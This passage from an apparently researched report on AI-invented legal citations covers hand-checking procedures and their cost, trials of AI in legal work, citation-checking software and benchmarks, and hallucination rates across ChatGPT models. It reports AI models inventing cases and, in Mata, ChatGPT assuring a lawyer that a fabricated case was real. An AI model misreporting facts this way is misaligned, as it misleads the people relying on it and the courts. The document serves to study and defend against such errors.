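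Judges could make the lesson clearer by stating two amounts, one for failing to check and one for misleading the court, and reducing only the second for candour. They could also order lawyers to check their citations. Bush's panel told Irion and Egli to file every authority they had cited, with the quoted passages highlighted. A court could impose the same duty for a year on any lawyer who files a false citation, and not accept an apology instead. A careful lawyer would have little to do beyond the work that Rule 11 already requires.

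## Checking a filing by hand: the procedure, its cost and why it is skipped

Checking a brief by hand mostly means opening the decisions it cites and reading them. The checker needs a case database, the finished brief, and the case record (the evidence, filings and orders already before the court).

The check has to be done on the final text because later edits can introduce errors. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025) collects explanations that lawyers gave to courts. One, from Washington, D.C., concerns a brief that was run through the editing programs Grammarly and ProWritingAid. The filed version contained added quotations and a nonexistent case, which, according to the explanation, nobody had noticed. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, relays the advice to review everything, including the basic facts, after drafting and editing.

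### The steps in order

1. List every authority, including those in footnotes and in the bracketed explanations that follow citations. Lawyers in Michigan told a court that they had missed incorrect AI text in the brackets after four cases in a single footnote.
2. Look up each case by volume and page. If nothing opens, search by name, court and year before concluding that the case does not exist. This step catches most invented cases.
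3. Match the name, court and year. This catches case-name mismatches, as well as invented cases whose numbers happen to lead to a real decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who cited a Pennsylvania decision called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*. The Westlaw number belonged to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York.
4. Open the cited page, in a copy that shows the printed volume's page numbers. This catches wrong page references. It also exposes citations that have no page reference, which one federal court in Ohio has said it will disregard.
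5. Compare every quotation word for word. This catches false quotations, including those that change only a word or two. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris*, the briefs credited real decisions with sentences that they do not contain. The judges looked for similar wording in other decisions and found none, so the lawyer had apparently not just confused two cases.
6. Read enough of the decision to confirm what it held. That normally means the facts, the question before the court, the whole section around the cited passage, and the outcome. The checker should also make sure that the passage is the court's own reasoning and not a dissent or a summary of one side's argument. This catches misrepresented authority.
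7. Check that the decision is still good law. A citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite or Lexis's Shepard's, lists later decisions that cite a case and flags those that reversed or overruled it. A brief can describe an overruled case accurately, so this problem falls outside the five kinds of AI citation error, but Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's database records it too.
8. Compare each factual statement with the record. In *State v. Coleman*, an Ohio case from 2026, a defence motion accused the prosecution of misconduct on the basis of inflammatory statements that ChatGPT had invented, according to NYSBA. No search of case law would have caught that.

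A saved copy of each cited decision, with the relevant passage marked, shows that somebody opened the decision and lets a supervisor check the brief against it in a few minutes. A Texas lawyer whose clerk had drafted a filing with AI told the court that his staff must now give him a marked printout of every cited case.

### Why a chatbot's confirmation is not a check

In *Mata*, ChatGPT said that a case it had invented was real, without looking anything up. A chatbot with a search engine can do better, but its answer is still the model's description of the search results. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that Google's AI search summaries still sometimes describe a nonexistent case based only on its citation. The description can contradict the search results, which may include a court's order to a lawyer who cited the same fake case.

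A specialist brand name does not guarantee accuracy either. A Louisiana lawyer said she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted research tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. She asked the court for permission to withdraw them. Her account does not establish what the product did, but it shows why the checker should retrieve the decision itself by volume and page. An AI tool can help locate a case, as long as a person then opens and reads it. Dedicated citation-checking software looks citations up, but it also makes errors.

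### What the check costs

The example is a brief with 20 authorities, 15 quotations and 15 statements about the record. The times below, in minutes, are assumptions for an experienced lawyer using a commercial database.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the authorities | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Find the case, match the name, open the cited page | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Compare quotations | 15 | 2 | 30 |
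| Read enough to confirm the holding | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| Check that the case is still good law | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Compare factual statements with the record | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **390 (6.5 hours)** |

The checks in the first three rows take 80 minutes and catch four of the five kinds of error. Reading for the holding takes three times as long and is the only reliable way to catch the fifth. A lawyer with only an hour and a half could therefore still prevent most of the embarrassing errors.

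Invented cases make the check longer. If the checker spends an hour on each one, 15 minutes searching for it and 45 minutes finding a real authority or rewriting the argument, two invented cases add two hours.

Judging whether the check uses up the time AI saves requires a measurement of that saving. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students completed six assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), students finished five of the six assignments 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview and 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI. The researchers also report productivity gains of 50% to 130%, but those figures must include better quality, because cutting the time by 37% only allows 59% more work per hour.

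For a brief that would take 20 hours without AI, a 12% saving is 2.4 hours and a 37% saving is 7.4 hours. The saving left after checking depends on how much of the 6.5 hours is extra work.

| Assumption | Net saving if AI cuts time by 12% | Net saving if AI cuts time by 37% |
|---|---|---|
| All 6.5 hours of checking are extra | −4.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Only the 4 hours of reading are extra | −1.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
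| None of the checking is extra | 2.4 hours | 7.4 hours |

### The verification-value paradox

The top row of the table resembles the argument in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025). Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, defines the net value of AI to a lawyer as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verifying the output. He argues that language models have no built-in connection to factual accuracy and that users can't see how the models reach an answer. Since lawyers must not mislead a court, they have to verify everything by hand. He concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a matching increase in the need to verify, so the net value is often negligible.

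Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a research task that normally takes 10 hours. An AI tool returns an answer with 25 citations, which take about eight hours to check. That is about 19 minutes per citation, nearly the same rate as in the example above, but both figures are guesses.

The main reply to Yuvaraj's paradox is that lawyers always had to do this checking. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data showing that AI-supplied cases take longer to verify than others. The objection is fair, and Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

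A commenter on the Slaw article answered that no data are needed, because a lawyer can search for a made-up case for a long time without finding it. Traditional research does not have this problem, since anyone who finds a case in a textbook or database knows that it exists.

The reply also confuses the work lawyers were obliged to do with the work they did. The Slaw article itself argues that many litigators rely on summaries and recycled briefs without reading the cases. For them, checking properly is extra work, even though they already had a duty to do it. Their shortcut was also safer before AI, because a citation copied from an old brief usually referred to a real case that somebody had read.

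For a lawyer who read the cases when researching by hand, the middle row of the table is probably the fairest comparison. If AI saves time by skipping that reading, the four hours it takes must be added back, but the lawyer would have done the rest of the check anyway. On that assumption, AI saves time overall if it cuts the 20 hours by more than 20%. Even if all the checking is extra, the break-even point is 32.5%, plus any time spent searching for invented cases. The trial used tools from 2024, and current models probably save more time.

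The claim that the work of checking and the work saved rise together is therefore too strong. The work of checking depends mostly on the number of authorities, while the work saved depends on how much research and writing the tool replaces. The tool could save a lot of work overall on a long, factual brief with six citations, but none on a short one with 30. Liu and colleagues did find some support for Yuvaraj in their tests of ChatGPT models. Newer models put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which are harder to check. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 models had since been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. A lawyer can reduce this burden by deleting citations that the argument does not need.

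Lawyers could also save time if they knew which parts of the output to trust. ABA Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers rarely have such evidence for their own tasks, and that a model's performance can change under the same name. Without that evidence, lawyers have to check everything or accept a risk they cannot estimate.

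### Speed and errors in controlled trials

Faster work did not always mean more false citations. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations and work done with Vincent AI contained three. Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations compared with no AI. These counts are too small to rank the tools with confidence. Quality improved in four of the six assignments, mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. There was little evidence of better accuracy, which matters more for citations.

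Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had run the first such trial, with 59 law students. Using GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 students summarized a legal rule from five supplied sources. Those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Later, all the students had 20 minutes to revise another memo with AI, and some of the strongest drafts got worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or very short of time, the conditions in which many of the lawyers in the sanctions cases used it. Because the students worked from supplied sources, the trial provides little evidence about invented cases.

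Two other trials suggest that AI helps most with checking when it directs the reader to the original text. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues tested 206 law students on legal complaints. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the 2026 paper's own trial, people reviewed debt-collection cases with a tool that supplied highlights and citations, and both speed and accuracy improved.

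None of these trials appears to have timed a complete citation check on a finished brief, the measurement most needed in the dispute over Yuvaraj's paradox.

### Why people skip the check

The lawyers in 404 Media's collection most often blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a paralegal to help draft the brief and did not review the authorities. A New York lawyer, whose husband had recently died, reviewed a clerk's draft without checking its citations. Others blamed the deadline, including an Indiana lawyer who had three days to file and said he had no time to review his paralegal's draft carefully. Some, including a California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $10,000, said they had not known that AI could invent cases.

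Excuses like these can be false. One New York lawyer blamed malware for altering his citations. He appears to be the lawyer in *Idehen v. Stoute-Phillip* who, according to NYSBA, later withdrew that story and admitted using Microsoft Copilot without checking the cases. The explanations also leave out people who skipped the check and were never caught.

Experiments avoid both problems, and they show that knowledge and experience help less than one might hope. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, which the researchers had altered for one group to include serious errors. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the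 group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the results do not apply directly to ordinary practice.

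A lawyer who doubts that a case exists can check in two minutes, while a radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to make a difficult judgment. A fixed rule to open every case should therefore help lawyers more than general advice to be sceptical.

Warnings about AI errors do not always lead people to check its output. In a Boston University experiment, students told that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources badly were more likely to verify its summaries, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. A similar warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and some participants said the time limit had made them verify less. In a Wharton School experiment, cash rewards for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer reduced reliance on faulty AI but did not eliminate it. Lawyers seldom get such feedback, since a lawyer whose false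 citation goes unnoticed has no sign that anything went wrong.

Checking may feel less worthwhile as models improve and false citations become rarer. Suppose one AI-assisted brief in 50 contains a false citation. A lawyer who spends 80 minutes checking each brief will spend about 67 hours for every false citation found. Most of that time will seem wasted, although a client could lose the case because of a single missed citation.

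### Self-represented litigants

People without lawyers have the same duty to check a filing but far fewer means of doing it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. In state courts, the same is true of about three-quarters of some 20 million cases a year.

Anyone can do much of the procedure with free sources. CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, and Google Scholar let users search court opinions by citation or name. Users can then find many invented cases and names that don't match their citations, read the decision and compare quotations against it.

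Free sources have three gaps. Some free copies lack the printed page numbers. Many decisions have only a Westlaw number, which works only in Westlaw, although a search by party name or docket number may still find the text elsewhere. And free sites can list later decisions that cite a case, but the litigant may have to read them to learn whether one overruled it. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* proposes that courts provide free access to all the printed reporters and to official versions of opinions. Until then, a public law library with a Westlaw or Lexis terminal is often the best option.

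A case that doesn't appear on a free site may still be real, but a litigant who can't open a decision can leave it out. Leaving out such cases prevents most errors without requiring a subscription. Citing fewer cases also makes the checking manageable. At 30 minutes per decision, reading five takes two and a half hours and reading 20 takes ten.

Confirming the holding is hardest for someone without legal training, and no database solves that. Lou and Shin argue that a model may build its answer on a litigant's mistaken idea of the law. The litigant then has little reason to doubt the answer, because it matches what they already believed. A legal aid clinic or court help desk may be able to catch the mistake, but a second chatbot given the same story may well repeat it.

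Many people apparently do not check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of acting on AI-generated legal advice, and most of the users did not mention verifying it. Some may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of litigants.

### Correcting an error after filing

A filer who discovers a false citation should tell the court and the other side at once, without waiting to learn whether anyone else has noticed. The notice should have a title that makes the problem obvious on the docket, because the judge in *Lexos* did not learn of the fabrications until months after the parties had filed papers about them. It could be as short as this:

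> The brief filed on March 3 cites *Smith v. Jones* on page 7. I cannot find any such case. ChatGPT generated the citation, and I did not check it before filing. I withdraw the argument in Part II, which relied on it. I have now checked every other authority in the brief and attach the results.

Each sentence prevents a mistake made in an earlier case. Naming the source avoids vague excuses that judges later have to disprove. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, the lawyer first described the nonexistent cases as citation or formatting errors, and later argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. Checking everything else avoids a partial correction like the one in *Lacey*.

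Withdrawing the argument is better than quietly replacing the citation, because the false case may have been the only reason to believe the argument. The lawyers in *LNU* offered real cases with similar names, but those did not support the brief either. If the filer finds genuine authority, the proper course is to ask permission to file a corrected brief, so that the other side can answer it.

A correction needs the same check as the original filing. Scientific American reports that a lawyer sanctioned by the Alabama Supreme Court in April 2026 promised not to cite made-up cases again, then cited more of them at the end of the next sentence.

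The filer should also review other papers that the same person or tool helped to write, tell the client, and save the chat history in case the court asks for it. A written record of the changes the office made can matter years later. A federal court in Wyoming sanctioned T. Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, in 2025 over eight nonexistent cases. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let Morgan appear in a case there and said he had not shown that he had learned from the episode, according to Calvert.

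Lawyers who find a false citation in an opponent's brief should report it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* treats reviewing the other side's citations as a professional obligation and warns that lawyers who ignore such errors may face criticism or sanctions. In *Billups*, the court said that opposing counsel should have alerted it to the hallucinations.

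## Checking citations automatically: what current tools catch and miss

Software can do some of the checking that might take a lawyer the 6.5 hours estimated for a brief with 20 authorities, but how much depends on the type of error. Looking up a case, matching a quotation and judging whether a decision supports an argument are separate tasks, and a program can be excellent at one and poor at another.

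### Looking up, matching and judging

A program can look up citations using only a database. It finds each citation in the text, searches for its volume and page, and compares the case name in the database with the one in the brief. This catches most invented cases and case-name mismatches. CourtListener's lookup service covers about 18.1 million citations and can check every citation in a block of text, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. That service is for software developers. CourtListener's page for ordinary users checks one citation at a time (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

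Even simple citation checks produce false alarms. LawNext (2025) tried CiteCheck AI, a LawDroid product that uses CourtListener's lookup, on a brief containing made-up citations. The tool caught them, but it gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also reported name mismatches where the brief had abbreviated a name, as in *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*.

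Checking whether a quotation appears in a decision requires the full text but little judgment. The program searches for the exact words, with some tolerance for brackets and omissions. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real filing, which attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309. The case exists, and the sentence resembles principles from the *Zubulake* rulings, but a text search would immediately show that the opinion does not contain it.

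Only a person or a language model can judge whether a decision supports the point in the brief. Checking that the decision is still good law requires a citator, and the established ones come with paid subscriptions. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

### How the LePhantomCite test works

LePhantomCite, the test set that Liu and colleagues built, covers all three jobs. It contains 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts.

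| Kind of error | Number in the full set | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 158 | Random numbers in a series that does not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" |
| Case-name mismatch | 189 | The name or the volume and page of another real case |
| Wrong page reference | 177 | An earlier page of the same decision |
| False quotation | 167 | One or two words replaced with synonyms |
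| Misrepresented authority | 416 | A rewritten statement of what the court held, or a real model's false statement |

They repeated each invented case or mismatch throughout the brief, so that a checker could not find it by comparing one mention with another.

The other 300 texts come from an earlier study in which language models stated the main holding of a case from its citation. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The remaining 258 are real errors made by models, and they make up most of the misrepresented authorities.

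Some of the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. A program with a list of genuine series could reject a planted citation to "Cal. Rptr. 4th" without a search, but that check would miss *Varghese*, the fake case in *Mata*, because its citation used a series that exists. The researchers also altered only citations that CourtListener contains, so a checker could usually find the true decision. They describe the test as a "controlled lower bound on verification difficulty".

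### What the models caught

Liu and colleagues ran five models on 390 texts reserved for testing. Each model worked first from the text alone, then as an agent that could look up citations, open and search opinions, search the web and keep a record of what it had confirmed. The agent had up to 30 steps per text. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with Opus 4.8.

They measured recall, the share of real errors that a checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. F1 combines the two:

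*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A checker with 100% recall and 10% precision has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of only 18%.

| Model | Recall without search → with search | Precision without search → with search | F1 without search → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% → 84.4% | 36.9% → 40.8% | 45.2% → 55.0% |
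| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% → 66.9% | 25.3% → 16.9% | 32.0% → 27.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% → 65.0% | 45.9% → 28.9% | 37.4% → 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% → 55.1% | 14.9% → 21.1% | 20.0% → 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 41.1% | 14.6% → 12.0% | 20.7% → 18.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | With search only: 62.8% | With search only: 76.1% | With search only: 68.8% |

Search helped every model find more errors, but for three of the five it also increased the share of flags that were false. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, the loss of precision outweighed the gain in recall.

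A lawyer checking one brief before filing may prefer GPT-5, which misses fewer errors but raises many false flags, while a court checking thousands of filings may prefer Claude Code's precision.

The totals don't show the large differences between kinds of error. The table below gives the number of errors of each kind, inferred from the percentages the researchers report.

| Kind of error | Number in the test portion | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
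|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 31 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case-name mismatch | 57 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | 53 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | 42 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented authority | 131 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 caught all 31 invented cases, but with so few examples, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Its page-reference score is also unstable, as Princeton CITP published an earlier figure of 18.2%.

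GPT-5 missed 49 of the 314 errors. In 18 of those cases, it ran out of steps before checking the citation, often after repeating searches that had already failed. In another 15, it stopped early, overlooked part of the text or gave its answer in the wrong format. With more steps and better software around it, the model could therefore catch many of the errors it missed.

That would further slow a process that is already slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and at that rate a brief with 20 citations would take about 90 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

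### Why most of GPT-5's flags were false

GPT-5's precision follows from its recall and F1 alone. Rearranging the formula gives:

*precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408*

This matches the 40.8% in the table, which is the share of flags that were correct. Each flag marks a passage, which may be a citation, a quotation or a statement of law. Liu and colleagues counted a flag as correct if it contained the marked error or lay inside it. About three in five flagged passages were therefore fine, but the figure does not measure how many flagged filings were.

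GPT-5 caught 265 errors and raised about 385 false flags, or roughly one false flag per excerpt. Some of the false flags may not have been entirely wrong. If a brief gives the wrong volume and page for a case, a quotation from that case will not appear at that location either. A checker that flags both the citation and the quotation gets credit for only one, and the other counts as a false flag.

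The researchers also reviewed many of GPT-5's apparent false flags and found 17 real mistakes by the original lawyers, which they then counted as errors. One brief cited 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. A correct flag therefore doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. The test portion has about 80 errors per 100 excerpts, far more than ordinary filings contain. If errors were ten times rarer and the checker raised the same number of false flags, it would raise only a tenth as many correct ones, so its precision would fall.

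| Errors per 100 excerpts | GPT-5 precision | Claude Code precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the test) | 41% | 76% |
| 8 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.7% | 3% |

At the lowest rate, someone using GPT-5 would review about 145 flags for each real error. That number is higher in the last row than in the first because there are fewer errors to find, not because the model performs worse.

### Newer models and the question of support

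Verma tested 14 model configurations on about 2,750 citations from court opinions and briefs. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have since released newer models. Verma gave each model a paragraph and the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page, and asked whether the citation supported the text.

When Verma replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. In a second test, run only on court opinions, Verma substituted another case from the same document, and the models caught 74% to 93%. This substitution is closer to a real misrepresentation because the subject matches. When Verma changed only the page number, the models caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

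The last result complicates Princeton CITP's view that GPT-5 scored poorly on page references because free databases lack page numbers, not because of the model's ability. Verma gave the models the text of the cited page, and they still accepted many wrong pages because those pages discussed the right topic. Free access to page numbers would help but probably would not solve the problem. Some of the changed pages may also have supported the point, in which case accepting them was not a mistake. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

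Newer models did not always catch more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more citations to the wrong page than the two smaller Claude models, but it wrongly flagged only 5.4% of valid citations in briefs, the lowest rate of any model. The older GPT-4o wrongly flagged about half. When told to verify that the cited page supported the claim, models caught a larger share of errors but also flagged more valid citations.

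Models did better in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which tested seven of them on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The models received the full opinion each time. The best models correctly sorted 97% of the claims into supported, contradicted or not addressed. They were worse at recognizing when an opinion did not address a claim than when it contradicted one. Accuracy fell most when a claim referred to a plausible precedent that the opinion never cited.

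The scores were probably higher because the task was easier. A language model had written the claims to be clearly true or false, whereas lawyers often cite a case by analogy, and reasonable readers can disagree about whether the case fits.

### Screening every filing

Verma's figures include the rate of false flags per valid citation, so they can be used to estimate a court clerk's workload. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings with 20 citations each, and ten of them cite three wrong cases each. At Claude Opus 4.6's rates for briefs, the software would catch 29 of the 30 errors if all 30 were unrelated cases, the easiest kind to spot. It would also flag about 1,080 valid citations, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. If the false flags fell at random, two-thirds of the clean filings would have at least one.

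Reviewing the flags at 12 minutes each would take about 220 hours, compared with 4,000 hours to read every cited case. That is still more than five weeks' work to find ten bad filings. The clerk could save time by starting with the filings that have the most flags, since fabricated citations tend to appear together.

A court should be even more careful about using raw flags as a measure of misconduct. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected an earlier automated audit of 50 survey papers on language models, which had reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced to a source. İlter read the references from the papers' source files, checked the doubtful ones by hand, and found that 0.14% were fabricated. Much of the original figure came from errors in extracting text from PDFs, the format of most court filings. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were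 in two papers.

Companies already sell screening software to courts. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* flags citations it cannot verify and sends them to staff for a decision. AI Clerk Review, from File & ServeXpress, can accept or reject filings automatically, but its advertised requirements cover matters such as signatures and service, not citations. No court appears to have confirmed screening every filing for false citations.

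Lawyers have more options, but there is little independent evidence about them. Counsel Stack advertises that its *Citation Verification API* checks quotations and holdings against more than 29 million citations in about 45 seconds, but it gives no error rates. Georgia Tech students built a free, open-source tool that checks whether a case exists and whether it supports the text, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). It takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. The team tried the tool on 26 real filings, but all of them contained false citations, so the trial could not show how often it would flag a clean filing.

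### What free databases lack

About 10% of the distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the briefs they studied were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they had only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Many of these are unpublished decisions, which never appear in the printed volumes. The test portion contains 132 such citations, all correct, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged 11%.

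The better agents also looked outside CourtListener. GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, there, but a web search turned up a federal court document that cited it. A citation in another court document is useful but not conclusive evidence that a case exists, since one immigration firm cited the same invented case in briefs for two different clients. Claude Code instead searched for the content of the opinion, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its Westlaw number is correct.

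GPT-5 left 33 of the 132 citations undecided, which was the right response to inconclusive evidence. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar limit when checking web links. Paywalls, blocking and other obstacles left 10% to 20% of the links unresolved, but 89% of a sample of these were live or merely blocked. A legal checker should likewise report "could not check" separately from "does not exist".

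However, cases missing from the database explain only a small part of the false flags. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 33 of these cases but raised about 385 false flags in all. Unless each missing case produced several flags, a complete database would not prevent most of the false flags.

Missing text also makes automatic checking harder. Nearly 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. PACER, the official federal records system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per query.

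### Proposals and objections

Liu and colleagues argue for free public access to case law and point to Canada as a model. CanLII, a free database run by a nonprofit, covers all Canadian courts and is largely complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But Princeton CITP notes that CanLII does not allow automated access, so free checking software cannot use it.

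Princeton CITP also proposes that courts screen filings automatically. Los Angeles County already uses AI tools, developed with Stanford, to check default judgments for defects. Judges would welcome the relief. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that judges say fabricated citations take time from more pressing matters.

The main objection to having courts screen citations is cost. Daily Journal's *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (2026) reports that emerging rules on accuracy could strain California courts' limited resources. Filers might also be less careful if they expect the court to catch their mistakes.

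Running the check before the court accepts a filing would reduce both problems. The filing website could show the flags to the filer, who knows which cases are real and has to correct the others. Court staff would then review only the flags that remained.

Walter (2026) proposes that filers submit the cited cases along with the brief, for software to check on arrival. This would give the software the text of decisions that free databases lack. Someone would still need to check that the copies are real, because the lawyers in *Mata* gave the court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. An article in the National Law Review suggests requiring a link from every citation to an authoritative source. Links would make invented cases easy to spot but would not show that a real case supports the argument. Self-represented litigants may also be unable to link to decisions available only by subscription.

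Better instructions for self-represented litigants would cost much less than any of these measures. New Jersey's December 2024 guide does not mention AI, false citations or the penalties for them, according to Princeton CITP. A revised guide could cover all three and direct readers to CourtListener's free lookup page.

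## How often models invent citations, and whether their confidence warns the user

Checking citations would take far less work if language models rarely invented them, or if the models marked the ones that might be wrong. Researchers have measured both, though mostly on models that developers have since replaced.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked language models factual questions about federal court cases, from who wrote an opinion to whether two decisions conflict. Stanford HAI reports that they ran more than 200,000 queries on each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Lou and Shin report error rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Most of these errors were false statements about cases that exist, so the figures don't show how often a model drafting a brief would invent a case.

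Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted invented cases and case-name mismatches as false.

About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The fall is too large to doubt. The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the researchers compared GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models, and the lowest of several measurements is usually partly luck. With roughly 1,000 citations per model, 1.23% is only about a dozen false ones. The results suggest that most of the improvement came by mid-2024, with no steady progress over the next year and a half.

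The requests imitated documents that had got people into trouble in court, so the rates may be lower in ordinary legal drafting. They may be higher for self-represented litigants. Lou and Shin think it plausible that vague, non-legal wording leads models to invent more citations, but they cite no test of this. The rates exclude false quotations, wrong page references and misrepresented authority, so the share of citations with any error must be higher. Newer models put more citations in each document, so a document can contain more false ones even when the rate falls.

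### What the rates mean for a 20-citation brief

If each citation has the same chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one false citation is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Share of citations that are false | Average number false in 20 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 1.3 | 74% |
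| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.1% (hypothetical) | 0.02 | 2% |

A low rate of invented citations can therefore still mean a high risk for a whole brief. For a brief with 20 citations to have less than a 1% chance of containing an invented one, the model would need to invent fewer than one citation in about 2,000.

However, the errors are probably not independent. A request for legal authority that doesn't exist, like Schwartz's in *Mata*, can produce one invented case after another, while a brief on a familiar point may contain none. If all of GPT-5.1's errors fell in one-fifth of the briefs, those briefs would average between six and seven false citations each, and the chance that a randomly chosen brief contained any would be about 20% instead of 74%.

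Clustering makes spot checks more useful. If seven of 20 citations are false, a lawyer who opens five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest. The chance falls to 25% if only one citation is false. A clean spot check can therefore rule out a brief like Feldman's in *Flycatcher*, which had 14 fake cases, but it can't rule out one invented case.

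### The newest models

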